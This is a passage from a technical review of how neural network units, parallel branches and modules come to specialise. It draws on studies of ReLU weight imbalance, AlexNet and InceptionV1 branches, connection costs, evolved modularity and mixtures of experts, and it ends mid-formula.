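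*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) proves a version of the race for ReLU units. Doubling a ReLU unit's outgoing weight and halving its incoming weights leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged. Two units can therefore compute the same function but have different imbalances between their incoming and outgoing weights.

In Wang's main example, eight student units start with identical contributions and learn from one teacher unit. When all eight have the same imbalance, they stay identical and each learns to produce an eighth of the teacher's output. In a second network, one unit has an imbalance of 32 and the other seven have −32. The first unit starts with an outgoing weight of about 5.7 and incoming weights with a length of about 0.02, while the other seven have these sizes reversed. The first unit learns to produce all of the teacher's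 output, and the contributions of the other seven shrink to zero. The two networks compute the same function as each other both before and after training.

The difference comes from how quickly the units can turn towards the teacher. Output-heavy units turn faster because the slope for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, and a short incoming weight vector changes direction more easily. At the start, the favoured unit can turn about 65,000 times as fast as the others. By the time the others have moved noticeably, it has removed the error that would have kept them turning. The proof requires a large imbalance, normally distributed random inputs and starting directions within 60° of the teacher's.

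Wang also tested a task with two features, where units could divide the labour, and found that their roles depended on both imbalance and starting direction. Eight student units started in different directions and learned from two teacher units. When units 1 and 4 were output-heavy, each learned one of the features, and the same happened with units 2 and 3 when they were output-heavy instead. Both results held for all 20 seeds, but in each case one output-heavy unit had started near each teacher unit. When both output-heavy units started nearer the same teacher unit, other units sometimes kept part of the other feature.

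Jarvis and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They used images of simple three-dimensional objects that varied in known properties, such as shape and colour. In a well-specialised network, each number would track a different property.

They multiplied the usual starting weights by a factor g in the early layers of the compressing half and by 1/g in its last layer. With g at 0.3, the ratio of the last layer's starting weights to those of the earlier layers is about 11 times its usual value. Smaller values of g separated the properties better, while reconstruction quality stayed about the same. This is closer to a division of labour than the two-pathway race is, but the evidence is limited to one data set and four seeds per setting.

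These experiments changed the recipe for drawing starting weights, not just the seed. A common recipe for ReLU networks draws incoming weights with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs. In a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, nearly every hidden unit would then have an imbalance close to −2, with a typical spread of about 0.1, and a new seed would hardly change that. Seeds matter more when there are only two hidden units with tiny incoming weights, because their random outgoing weights may be nearly equal in one run and very unequal in the next.

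Seeds can also affect whether training succeeds. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) finds that training reaches the best possible solution from some starting weights but gets stuck in worse ones from others.

With suitable data, units specialise without any special starting weights. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the output. They counted a unit as specialised if its incoming weights pointed almost entirely along directions that mattered for a single cluster:

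| Type of unit | Active units (of 4,096) | Share specialised |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 431 | 77.7% |

Randomly oriented weights gave a share of zero. The ReLU networks had a lower share than the GELU networks but more specialised units in total (roughly 600 versus 330). About two-thirds of the specialised ReLU units also got most of their activity from their own cluster.

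The share of specialised ReLU units varied by less than a percentage point across three runs with different starting weights and data orders. This fits the teacher–student results, in which the structure of the task determines which roles exist. However, three runs are few, and the clusters were artificial and may have been more clearly separated than those in real data.

### Forgetting earlier tasks

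Whether units specialise can matter later even if it doesn't affect accuracy at first. Neural networks often lose an old ability when they learn a new one. Jarvis and colleagues studied this by training a student network with two hidden units on two teacher networks in succession, each with one hidden unit. The student used the same hidden units for both tasks but had separate outgoing weights for each task.

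If one unit learns the first task and the other stays idle, the student has a spare unit for the second task. When the tasks are very different, it can use the spare unit and leave the first one unchanged. When they are almost the same, reusing the first unit does little harm. Forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity, when the tasks are similar enough for the student to reuse the first unit but different enough that changing this unit damages what it learned from the first task.

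If both units share the first task, neither is free for the second. The student reuses both, so it forgets the first task most when the two tasks are most different. A specialised student can do the same if its outgoing weights for the second task start out large and unequal, because these also encourage reuse. Jarvis and colleagues found similar patterns when networks learned to classify two sets of five handwritten digits, one after the other, with zero to five digits in common.

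Specialisation also affects a standard remedy for forgetting, elastic weight consolidation. This method estimates how important each weight was to the first task, then adds a penalty to the loss for the second:

(ξ/2) Σ Fᵢ(Wᵢ − Wᵢ*)²

Wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the first task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and ξ sets the strength of the penalty. In a specialised student, the penalty holds the unit used for the first task in place and leaves the unused unit free to learn. Jarvis and colleagues found that ξ values of 0.01 and 0.0001 each gave low errors on both tasks.

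In an unspecialised student, both units are equally important, so the penalty cannot restrict changes to one while leaving the other free to change. With the penalty strength ξ set to 1, the student retained the first task but could not learn the second, while at 0.000001 it learned the second but forgot the first.

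## When do identical branches trained together take different jobs?

Larger parts of a network that train together share an error, just as hidden units in one layer do. A branch is one such part, a module that runs in parallel with others for some layers and receives no input from them until they rejoin. Identical branches are as interchangeable as identical hidden units, but they often end up doing different things.

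### AlexNet's two branches

The best-known case is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built in 2012. Because they trained it on two graphics processors, they split its early layers into two branches, which rejoined only after the second layer. The training objective did not specify what either branch should detect, but after training, the first layer of one branch held black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. The first layer of the other held detectors for broad areas of colour.

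*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that this split recurs consistently when AlexNet is retrained. It also appears in other architectures with two branches in their first few layers, and in networks trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. AlexNet's later layers also have branches, but the pattern there is faint. Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters of units, each in one branch or the other, and warn that these are hard to tell from noise.

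### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

They found clearer cases in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier with nine blocks of four parallel branches. The branches in a block differ in how many units they have and in filter size, which is the area of the layer below that feeds into each unit. In a layer called mixed3b, the branch with the largest filters, 5×5, has 96 of the 480 units but all 30 of the detectors for curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes. If the detectors were spread at random among the layer's units, the probability that all 30 would be in this branch would be less than (96/480)³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹. In the layer before, mixed3a, the 5×5 branch has 32 of the 256 units and all nine of the detectors that distinguish colour from black and white.

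These odds are somewhat overstated if Voss and colleagues noticed the groups while browsing the units rather than predicting them, but the margin is so large that the clustering is hardly in doubt. Its cause is less certain because the branches are not identical. A curve extends over several positions, so a unit with a 5×5 filter may detect one better than a unit with a 1×1 or 3×3 filter.

Voss and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They argue that if only filter size mattered, the 5×5 branches of mixed3a and mixed3b should hold the same kinds of detector, because these neighbouring layers have similar features at the same scale. Instead, the mixed3a branch has colour detectors but no curve detectors, and the reverse is true in mixed3b. Filter size is therefore not the whole explanation, but this comparison cannot show that branches with equal filters would have specialised differently.

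Later evidence strengthens the case that filter size matters. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied five deeper layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, where single units often respond to several unrelated things. In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch favoured complex shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suspected. In the next four layers, it favoured animals, starting with animals in particular positions or orientations and ending with particular dog breeds. Colour features in mixed4d relied heavily on a 1×1 branch instead.

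Bozoukov attributes the similarity between layers to circuits that link the 5×5 branches. But all four branches rejoin at the end of each block, so a 5×5 branch has equal access to the outputs of all the previous block's branches. It does share its filter size with the previous 5×5 branch. The concentration was also only partial, since the 5×5 units accounted for roughly 40 to 60% of the strength of a typical animal feature in mixed4d. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full catalogue of features.

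### The same grouping without branches

Voss and colleagues suggest that branches bring out a grouping that ordinary networks already contain. To test this, they examined versions of InceptionV1 whose first two convolutional layers have no branches. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the sizes of the weights between those layers, ignoring sign. These patterns show which units tend to connect strongly to the same partners. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white units, and the second seemed to follow frequency, meaning how fine the detail is that each unit detects.

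A small example shows why such a grouping would matter. Suppose the first layer has two edge units and two colour units, and the second layer has two units that mainly use edges and two that mainly use colour. Connections within a kind have strength 0.9 and connections between kinds have strength 0.1, so the total strength is 8. Splitting the network into an edge branch and a colour branch removes the eight weak connections, which make up 10% of the total strength. Splitting it so that each branch has one unit of each kind in each layer removes 50% of the total strength.

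If frequency is the second pattern, a network with more than two branches should also divide by frequency. Voss and colleagues confirmed this in a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch handled fine black-and-white patterns, one medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, one medium colour patterns, and one broad areas of colour. This evidence comes from a single small model.

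The grouping explains why this split loses little, but not how training produces it. Voss and colleagues propose a feedback loop between layers. If one branch starts with slightly more edge detectors, its second layer learns features made from edges, such as corners, because it can read only that branch. The gradient then pushes the first layer towards features that help to detect corners, which produces more edge detectors. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it.

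### What a shared error adds

The loop operates inside one branch, but joint training also links the branches to each other. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (Brokman and Gilboa, 2022) shows that when a network adds the outputs of identical branches, each branch's gradient contains the error of the whole network, just as each hidden unit's does. Once the network gets an example right, that example stops changing any of the branches.

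Suppose the desired output is 1 on two examples, P and Q. Branch 1 already outputs 0.9 on P and 0 on Q, while branch 2 outputs 0 on both. With a squared loss on the sum of their outputs, the shared error is −0.1 on P and −1 on Q, so Q has ten times as much influence on branch 2 as P, other things being equal. If branch 2 trained alone, its error would be −1 on both examples, and it would learn P as readily as Q.

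However, branch 1 has the same error on Q as branch 2 and may learn it first. The two branches could also output 0.5 each, which fits just as well as 1 and 0. The outcome depends on how fast each branch learns, as in the race between two pathways.

Brokman and Gilboa saw several of these outcomes in small tasks with four training examples, where each branch was a single unit. Usually one branch was active on a given example, but sometimes two shared it. Adding branches hardly changed the number that were active, so most branches in a larger network were silent rather than specialised.

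Brokman and Gilboa also trained 16 small identical classifiers as the branches of one network on CIFAR-10. Some branches contributed a great deal and others almost nothing. Of the two most informative, one was most confident on close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and the other on pictures of their whole bodies. They inferred this from the 2% of images on which each branch was most confident, and for horses the pattern also held in the top 7%. Removing each branch and measuring the accuracy on close-ups and whole bodies would be a stronger test, because the network adds the branches' outputs together and one branch's confident output can cancel another's.

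Attention heads are also identical parallel parts. Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, studied a small vision transformer that sorts photographs into 100 classes. They froze the network and trained new classifiers on its internal activity to see which classes each unit helped to identify. Each head mainly helped to identify its own subset of classes, most clearly in the last blocks. Filter size cannot explain this, since the heads have the same design. But the evidence comes from the added classifiers, so the network itself may not use these differences between heads.

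### Two identical branches and two tasks

A cleaner test needs identical branches, tasks known in advance, and ablation of the network's own output. Li and Deza (2021) ran one in *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*. Their images were small striped patches that varied in angle, size and colour. Two branches received every image, and a final linear layer combined their outputs into two estimates, such as angle and size. After training, Li and Deza set one branch's output to zero and measured the mean squared error again.

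They first used unequal branches. One was convolutional, which should suit angles because it can easily learn to detect edges. The other was fully connected, which should suit the average colour of an image. They then used two identical convolutional branches, with size in place of colour as the second task. In a third experiment, they trained the identical branches on angle and size in turn instead of together. These are the average errors on the angle task:

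| Branches and training | Both branches | One branch alone | The other alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, tasks together | 0.0074 | 0.0074 | 0.3367 | 0.3367 |
| Identical, tasks together | 0.0079 | 0.0498 | 0.2724 | 0.3381 |
| Identical, switching every epoch | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.3392 | 0.3392 |
| Identical, switching every 10 epochs | 0.0835 | 0.1247 | 0.2453 | 0.3397 |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. The first row averages ten seeds and the others five.

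The unequal branches divided the work completely, and the division matched the difference that Li and Deza had built into them. In all ten runs, the convolutional branch estimated the angle and the fully connected branch estimated the colour, although the latter had only about a third as many weights.

With identical branches, one branch still did most of the angle task. The other branch alone had an average error of 0.2724, little better than the 0.3381 with neither branch. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.0832 for the first branch alone and 0.1229 for the second. Four runs with an error of about 0.008 and one with an error of about 0.216 would produce the first branch's figures, so a single branch may have done the whole angle task in most runs.

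A division of labour also requires the other branch to do more of the size task. Li and Deza report that the tasks consistently went to different branches, but their labels cast doubt on this. They labelled the branches by their effect on the size task and describe "conv 1" as more important for size, yet conv 1 also has the low error on angle. If the labels are correct, one branch did most of both tasks, so the network was lopsided rather than specialised. The labels may be swapped in one place, but the angle errors alone cannot show whether they are.

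Li and Deza also varied how much each task counted towards the loss, but even a heavy weighting towards one task did not make the network give it more capacity. When they trained the unequal branches on a single task, one branch did all of it and the other went unused, whereas identical branches were more likely to share the task. Joint training alone therefore does not always confine a task to one branch. It is more likely to do so when there is a second task or a built-in difference between the branches.

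### Taking the tasks in turn

This sharing led Li and Deza to ask whether identical branches would also share two tasks learned in turn. They trained the network on only one task for a set number of epochs, then only on the other, for 500 epochs in all. To limit forgetting, they added the penalty from elastic weight consolidation.

When the tasks switched every epoch, each task came to depend on a single branch. Removing the branch that was worse at angles left the angle error at 0.0065, while removing the better one raised it to 0.3392, the same as removing both. When the tasks switched every 10 epochs, both branches contributed to both tasks, although each task still relied more on one of them. Switching every 20 epochs did not reduce specialisation further.

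The shared error may explain this. With rapid switching, each branch receives errors from both tasks at nearly the same stage of training, much as in joint training. During a long period of training on angles, there is no size error for the second branch to reduce, so it can keep learning about angles until the first branch has removed the angle error.

However, the longer spells also raised the network's angle error with both branches intact to about 13 times its level with switching every epoch. The branches may share the task because neither has learned it properly, or because the penalty on changing weights pushes new learning into whichever branch is still free to change. Running the same schedules without the penalty, or comparing only networks with equal error, would help separate these explanations.

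### When identical branches stay alike

The training objective can determine whether identical branches specialise. In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways* (2021), Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues built a video network with two identical pathways that split after the first layer and rejoin at the end. They trained it on clips of human actions in two ways, each with one loss for the whole network.

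When the network learned to predict its own representation of the next part of a clip, one pathway became better at recognising objects and the other at judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. Their activity also resembled different areas of the mouse visual cortex, which has partly separate routes for recognition and movement. When the network instead learned to name the action in each clip, both pathways developed similar representations, closer to those in the recognition areas.

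The architecture and the clips were the same, so the difference came from the objective or from the training settings that went with it. Bakhtiari and colleagues argue that prediction requires information about both an object's shape and its motion, which are hard to combine because tracking either one means ignoring the other. Naming an action may not require both. A network with a single pathway and the prediction objective learned mostly the shape information used for recognition, which suggests that the two kinds of information compete when they share units.

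The two-pathway network scored 93.5% on the prediction task, compared with 94.6% for the single pathway, but it had about a third fewer weights. Specialisation may therefore have helped it use its weights efficiently, though the experiment does not separate that benefit from other effects of the design.

### Which branch takes which job

AlexNet's split recurs from run to run, but the branch that handles colour can change. If both branches draw their starting weights from the same distribution, any pair of starting weights is as likely as the same pair swapped between the branches. If training also treats the branches alike, swapping their starting weights swaps the roles they end up with. Each branch therefore has a 50% chance of becoming the colour branch when one forms.

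Bakhtiari (2022), in *Modeling specialized pathways of mammalian visual system with Artificial Neural Networks*, confirms that the seed affects which pathway takes which role in the two-pathway video network. The roles depended mainly on slight statistical differences between the pathways' starting weights. Giving one pathway an extra loss for estimating the viewer's own movement improved the motion pathway, but did not fully control which pathway took that role. Training one pathway on this task before joint training did control which one became the motion pathway.

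The seed can also affect which features end up together. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) finds that deep parallel pathways tend to concentrate each feature in one pathway, but which pathway depends on the starting weights. If each choice were an independent coin toss, two features would land in the same pathway half the time, and the other pathway might learn little. A recurring split like AlexNet's therefore needs something that keeps related features together, such as the strong connections between colour units in successive layers.

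## Do sparse connections and scarce resources make modules specialise?

Modules that exchange information throughout are less clearly separated than parallel branches. One module can send its results to the other, which then doesn't have to compute them, but it can also send so much detail that both learn the same thing. Limiting the connections between modules encourages them to specialise, but in a carefully controlled test only a severe limit had much effect. Small modules and unrelated inputs also helped.

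### One bit between two modules

Béna and Goodman varied these conditions separately in their two-digit task. Their modules are recurrent networks, whose units feed activity back to one another and update over two to five time steps. In the main experiment, each module has 25 units, receives one digit and has its own outputs. The module with the largest output value determines the network's answer.

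Suppose the rule is to name the first digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the second digit otherwise. The first module sees a 0 and the second sees a 3. An ideal trial would go like this:

1. The first module recognises the 0 and signals "even" to the second.
2. The second module recognises the 3 and signals "odd" to the first.
3. The signals differ, so the second digit is the answer.
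4. The second module produces a large output value for 3, and the first keeps its output values low.

Each signal is a single bit. The second module does not need information about whether the other digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

Béna and Goodman trained each network on this rule and its reverse together, so the network had to give 0 as a second answer in this trial. The first rule alone would favour the second digit, because it is the answer for the 50% of pairs that differ in parity and also matches the answer for the 10% with two identical digits.

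### Weak specialisation at high modularity

Structural modularity, Q, cannot exceed 0.5 for two equal modules. Specialisation stayed weak even when Q was above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the limit. The probing, ablation and correlation measures all followed this pattern.

The sharp rise comes partly from how Q works. In these networks, cutting the connections between the modules from ten each way to one removes 90% of them but raises Q by only 0.014.

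Béna and Goodman report that the most sparsely connected networks were only about 60% accurate, and that accuracy rose as they added connections. A network that always named the second digit would score 60% on one rule and 50% on the other. The networks with the most specialised modules had therefore barely learned to combine the two digits. Their specialisation is unsurprising, because a module that sees one digit and receives almost no signals has little chance to learn about the other digit.

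### What else affected specialisation

Béna and Goodman then varied the data, the size of the modules and the way they connected to the inputs and outputs:

| Condition | More specialisation | Less specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the two inputs | Independent | Often identical |
| Type of image | Different letters for each module | The same digits for both |
| Units per module | Few | Many |
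| Connections between modules | Few | Many |
| Inputs | One image per module | Both images to both modules |
| Readout, the layer that gives the answer | Shared | Separate, with the modules competing |
| Layer just before the readout | Five units | None |

Correlated inputs prevented specialisation because one digit revealed a lot about the other. Real data often have such correlations. For example, a horse is more likely than a car to have a green background. However, part of the effect may come from the measure. Suppose the two digits are identical in half of all pairs, and a module recognises the first digit perfectly but carries no other information. Repeating the first digit would still give the correct second digit 50% of the time. If the probes used pairs like these, the module's corrected scores would be 1 for the first digit and 0.44 for the second. Two such modules, one recognising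 the first digit and the other the second, would have a specialisation index of only 0.56.

The effect of scarce resources depended on which digits each module received. When each module received one digit, the number of connections mattered most, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on module size, appearing when the modules were too small for either one to recognise both digits. A module with spare capacity can learn both, and the task does not penalise it for doing so.

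Competition between separate readouts reduced specialisation. Only the winning module's output enters the loss, so the other module learns only through the connections between them. One module often came to make most of the decisions, especially in densely connected networks, and this imbalance lowers the specialisation index. With a shared readout, which seemed to coordinate the modules, specialisation appeared even without extreme limits on resources. Adding a narrow layer before the readout increased specialisation further, perhaps because the modules had to do more of the computation themselves.

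### Changes within a trial

A module's degree of specialisation can also change from one time step to the next. Béna and Goodman tracked it in networks with separate inputs and a shared readout. When the images stayed the same throughout a trial, densely connected modules lost much of their specialisation as soon as they began to communicate, but lost no more afterwards. All the information was available from the start, so one exchange may have been enough to share it.

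They then blended each image with a changing mixture of other images, so that every time step brought new evidence about the digit and made it useful for the modules to keep communicating. Specialisation in densely connected modules now kept falling over the trial, especially when there was a lot of noise.

In a third version, each digit emerged from the noise at a random moment. Neither module specialised before a digit appeared. If the first digit appeared alone, the first module specialised in it, and the second module then began to specialise in it too, because it had no digit of its own to process. Once both digits were visible, each module specialised in its own, and this specialisation then faded. These changes happened faster in networks with more connections.

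A single measurement can therefore be misleading, because two modules may look alike at the end of a trial even though each specialised in a different digit a few steps earlier. But these results come from probes, so the second module's shift towards the first digit may mean only that signals about that digit had reached it.

### Why separate tasks are easier to divide

Identical branches can divide two tasks more readily than these modules divide two digits. In Li and Deza's experiment with striped patches, one of two identical branches was mainly responsible for estimating the angle, although both branches received every image. Two features of their design may explain this.

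The first is that angle and size were separate answers. One branch could estimate the angle by itself, so the other did not need to learn about angles. The parity rule's answer, however, depends on both digits. The module that gives the answer can therefore reduce the loss by learning more about the other digit, even if this duplicates the other module's work.

The other is that the branches could not communicate before the final layer. Connections between modules can carry a parity bit, but enough of them can also carry the digit's identity, and the task does not penalise this.

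The comparison is imperfect because Li and Deza switched off whole branches, while Béna and Goodman relied mainly on probes. A better test would keep the two recurrent modules and their connections but have the network name each digit separately. If the modules then specialised even with many connections, the need for a joint answer would be the main obstacle to specialisation.

### What the data and the architecture must supply

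In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) analysed mathematically what a module needs to specialise. They started from the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" will probably understand "brown cat". A network can do this if it learns about colours and animals separately, but not if it memorises each pair.

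In the main example, a network learns about eight objects that are large or small, square or round, and red or blue. Each object also has its own identity input, which is on only for that object. The network must produce left or right turns that depend on the features, and a unique label for each object. It can work out the turns from the features or memorise them object by object. Both methods fit the training data, but only the first works for a new object.

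Learning how features relate to turns is a smaller problem within the larger one. The full data set has rank 8, meaning it contains eight independent patterns, so a network must be trained on all eight objects to learn everything. The features have rank 3, so three objects are enough to learn how they relate to turns, as long as no two are exact opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. A random set of three objects meets this condition 57% of the time, and a random set of four contains three suitable objects 91% of the time.

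However, a network trained by gradient descent doesn't treat the smaller problem separately. Jarvis and colleagues studied linear networks with one hidden layer, which learn the data as a set of modes. Each mode links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs, and its strength at time t is

π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) e^(−2λt/τ)]

Here π₀ is the mode's starting strength, λ measures how strongly its input and output patterns correlate in the data, δ measures how much the input pattern varies, and τ sets the time scale. The strength levels off at λ/δ, and modes with a larger λ develop sooner.

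The difficulty is that features and identities always occur together. Whenever "large" is on, so is the identity input of some large object. The mode that links size to a turn therefore includes the identity inputs as well. If there are n features and k copies of each identity input, each with strength r, their equations imply that the identity inputs contribute this share of the turn signal for a familiar object:

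k r² / (k r² + 2ⁿ)

With three features, three copies and a strength of 1, the share is 3/11, or about 27%. A new object lacks this contribution because the network has never trained on its identity input. Jarvis and colleagues count any such contribution as a failure to separate the two problems. This standard is strict, because the features alone might still indicate the correct turn.

A network with one shared hidden layer provably fails this standard for every data set of this kind. Giving the turns and the labels separate hidden layers stops the features from influencing the labels, but the identity inputs still contribute 27% of the turn signal, because the formula does not depend on the labels. Only a completely separated network meets the standard, with one module linking features to turns and another linking identities to labels.

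A test with images supported part of the theory. Jarvis and colleagues trained networks to identify three handwritten digits shown side by side, both individually and as a whole number from 0 to 999. In an ordinary network, errors on the digits could not fall fully until errors on the whole number had fallen too. They then divided the network into two halves, one for each kind of answer. This divided network was the only one that identified the digits almost perfectly in new images. Both halves received the same image, so separating the outputs was enough here, perhaps because the images had no equivalent of the identity inputs.

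According to this theory, to specialise, a module needs data with a part it can learn on its own and an architecture that keeps everything else away from it. The most sparsely connected networks with separate inputs come close to this, and every added connection moves them further from it. The theory does not explain how a network could find the right separation by itself, because the designer supplies the separation in these examples.

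### Goals that change

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules emerge in networks that start without them when the networks' goal keeps changing but always contains the same subgoals. They tested this with simulated evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies the best networks in a population and randomly changes the copies.

One of their tasks uses an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The goal might be to detect whether there is an object on both sides, and later whether there is one on either side. Suppose a network has one unit that outputs 1 for an object on the left, another that outputs 1 for an object on the right, and a final unit that adds the two outputs. With a threshold of 2, the final unit responds only when there are objects on both sides, and with a threshold of 1 it responds when there is an object on either side.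 This network can switch goals by changing that one threshold, while a network that mixes the two sides throughout may need many changes, so frequent switching favours the network with separate detectors.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. For modules to evolve and persist, the goals must share subgoals and keep changing. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review, reports that randomly changing goals did not produce modules and that modularity declined once the goals stopped changing.

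The effect also depends on the model. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks with alternating targets did not become more modular under any combination of settings, even when only half the genes had changing targets.

Networks that evolve under changing goals adapt quickly when their subgoals appear in a new combination. This is indirect evidence that their modules perform the subgoals. Examining what individual units compute would test this more directly.

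### A cost for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested another pressure and examined individual units. They evolved networks on the retina task with a fixed goal of detecting objects on both sides. In one condition, selection depended only on accuracy. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The connection cost affected selection only 25% of the time, so accuracy remained more important.

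Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, each with a different random seed. The last row comes from additional runs, in which perfectly accurate networks had to switch to detecting an object on either side.

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a perfect detector for each side | 0% | 39% |
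| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt to the new goal | 65 | 3 |

The perfect detectors are the best evidence that function became modular as well as wiring. In each network that had them, one unit solved the left half of the problem and another solved the right half. Most runs with a connection cost produced no such pair, even though their wiring was typically much more modular.

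Connection costs also made the wiring more modular on a task with no separate parts to divide between modules, though they raised Q less than on the original task. The network had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina.

Clune and colleagues also explain why selecting for accuracy alone did not produce modules. They searched for accurate networks with different amounts of wiring and levels of modularity, and found perfectly accurate ones both with and without modules, so selection for accuracy did not favour the modular ones. Among the perfectly accurate networks with little wiring, however, those with less wiring tended to be more modular.

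The networks did not become modular even when random changes were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. Selection apparently kept replacing networks that had lost useful connections. A penalty on connections instead favours networks that remain accurate with less wiring.

With a fixed goal, penalising connections produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and combining the two produced more. But these networks evolved through random changes and selection, and gradient descent may behave differently. Clune and colleagues note that an early study of learning networks found more modularity when it penalised long connections, but later work with other learning methods did not reproduce this.

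### Units with positions in space

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied a similar cost to networks trained by gradient descent. They gave every unit a position in space and added a penalty for long, strong connections. Leaving out a smaller term for each unit's bias, the loss is

prediction loss + λ Σ d|w|

where w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike the prediction loss, the penalty depends on the order of the units, because moving a unit changes the length of its connections.

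Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections that it cannot shorten without making the predictions worse. Liu and colleagues therefore also swapped units within a layer, along with their weights, whenever this reduced the total length.

They tested the method on a network with four inputs that had to calculate two formulas. One formula used only the second and fourth inputs, and the other used only the first and third. The trained network split into two unconnected modules, one for each formula. The modules must have specialised in function as well as wiring, because neither could receive the inputs that the other formula needed. The method raised the error slightly, from 0.0058 to 0.0074.

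Visible modules did not always have separate tasks. In another experiment, a network that had to add two numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules, which all contributed to the same answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting. Removing one module reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. Accuracy should have fallen less if the modules were interchangeable, so each must have contributed something the other two could not replace. But this does not show that they performed different parts of the addition.

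*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes earlier work on recurrent networks in which the units had positions in space and long-range communication was penalised. The networks still performed their tasks well, and they developed sparse, modular wiring with a "small-world" structure, in which most connections are local but a few shortcuts keep all the units within a few steps of each other. Modular wiring does not by itself establish a division of labour between the modules.

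Béna and Goodman point out that the studies by Achterberg and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues both needed more than a simple connection cost to produce modules. Liu and colleagues also swapped units. It is therefore unclear whether a connection cost would be enough on its own.

Function can also become modular without spatial grouping. In *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, Liu, Khona and colleagues report that recurrent networks that learn many tasks form clusters of units that specialise in computations shared by several tasks, but the units in a cluster do not end up close together in space. A varied set of tasks can therefore encourage specialisation without a penalty on distance, and adding one could affect where the specialised units are.

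### Making two halves independent

A more recent experiment put pressure on the modules' activity instead of their wiring. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, divided the units of a recurrent network into two groups in advance. They then trained the network to perform its task while reducing the mutual information between the groups, which is

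I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about one group's activity, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the other group's activity is known. The mutual information is zero if the two groups are statistically independent.

One task was to remember two unrelated bits. If both groups stored both bits, the mutual information between the groups would be at least two bits. If each group stored a different bit, it could be zero. The penalty therefore discourages duplication, but it still allows a lopsided solution, because the mutual information is also zero if one group stores both bits and the other is silent.

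The networks performed well on this task and on another, separating two mixed chaotic signals. Tomoda and colleagues report clear functional modularity and moderate structural modularity. The functional division, measured from correlations between units, appeared earlier in training than the modular wiring. The researchers suggest that specialisation probably drives the change in structure, but the functional division may also have appeared first because the penalty acts directly on activity.

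In networks with a spatial penalty, however, structure can develop before function. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that the influence of geometry on *bioRNNs*, recurrent networks with a brain-like spatial layout, appeared first and then partly weakened as the networks learned their task. Which comes first may therefore depend on whether the training method constrains structure or function.

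## How do competition and routing turn identical modules into specialists?

The modules described so far all learn from every input, and limits on their wiring or activity make them less likely to duplicate one another's work. A mixture of experts instead controls how much each module learns from each input. It has several parallel modules, called experts, and a gate that weights their contributions. An expert that starts out slightly better on some inputs learns more from them than the other experts do, so a small random advantage can grow into a specialisation.

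### Responsibility and the gate

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, wanted to avoid the coupling of the shared loss, in which a change in one module changes what all the others need to learn. Their loss judges each expert's output separately:

E = −log Σᵢ gᵢ exp(−½eᵢ²)

Here eᵢ² is the squared difference between expert i's output and the desired output. The gate is a small network that takes the input and assigns each expert a positive weight gᵢ. The weights add up to 1.

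In the earlier example with a target of 5 and outputs of 3 and 7, the shared loss changed neither network. This loss instead gives each expert a squared error of 4, so both move towards 5.

Gradient descent moves each expert's output by an amount proportional to its error times its share of the responsibility, which is

rᵢ = gᵢ exp(−½eᵢ²) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−½eⱼ²)

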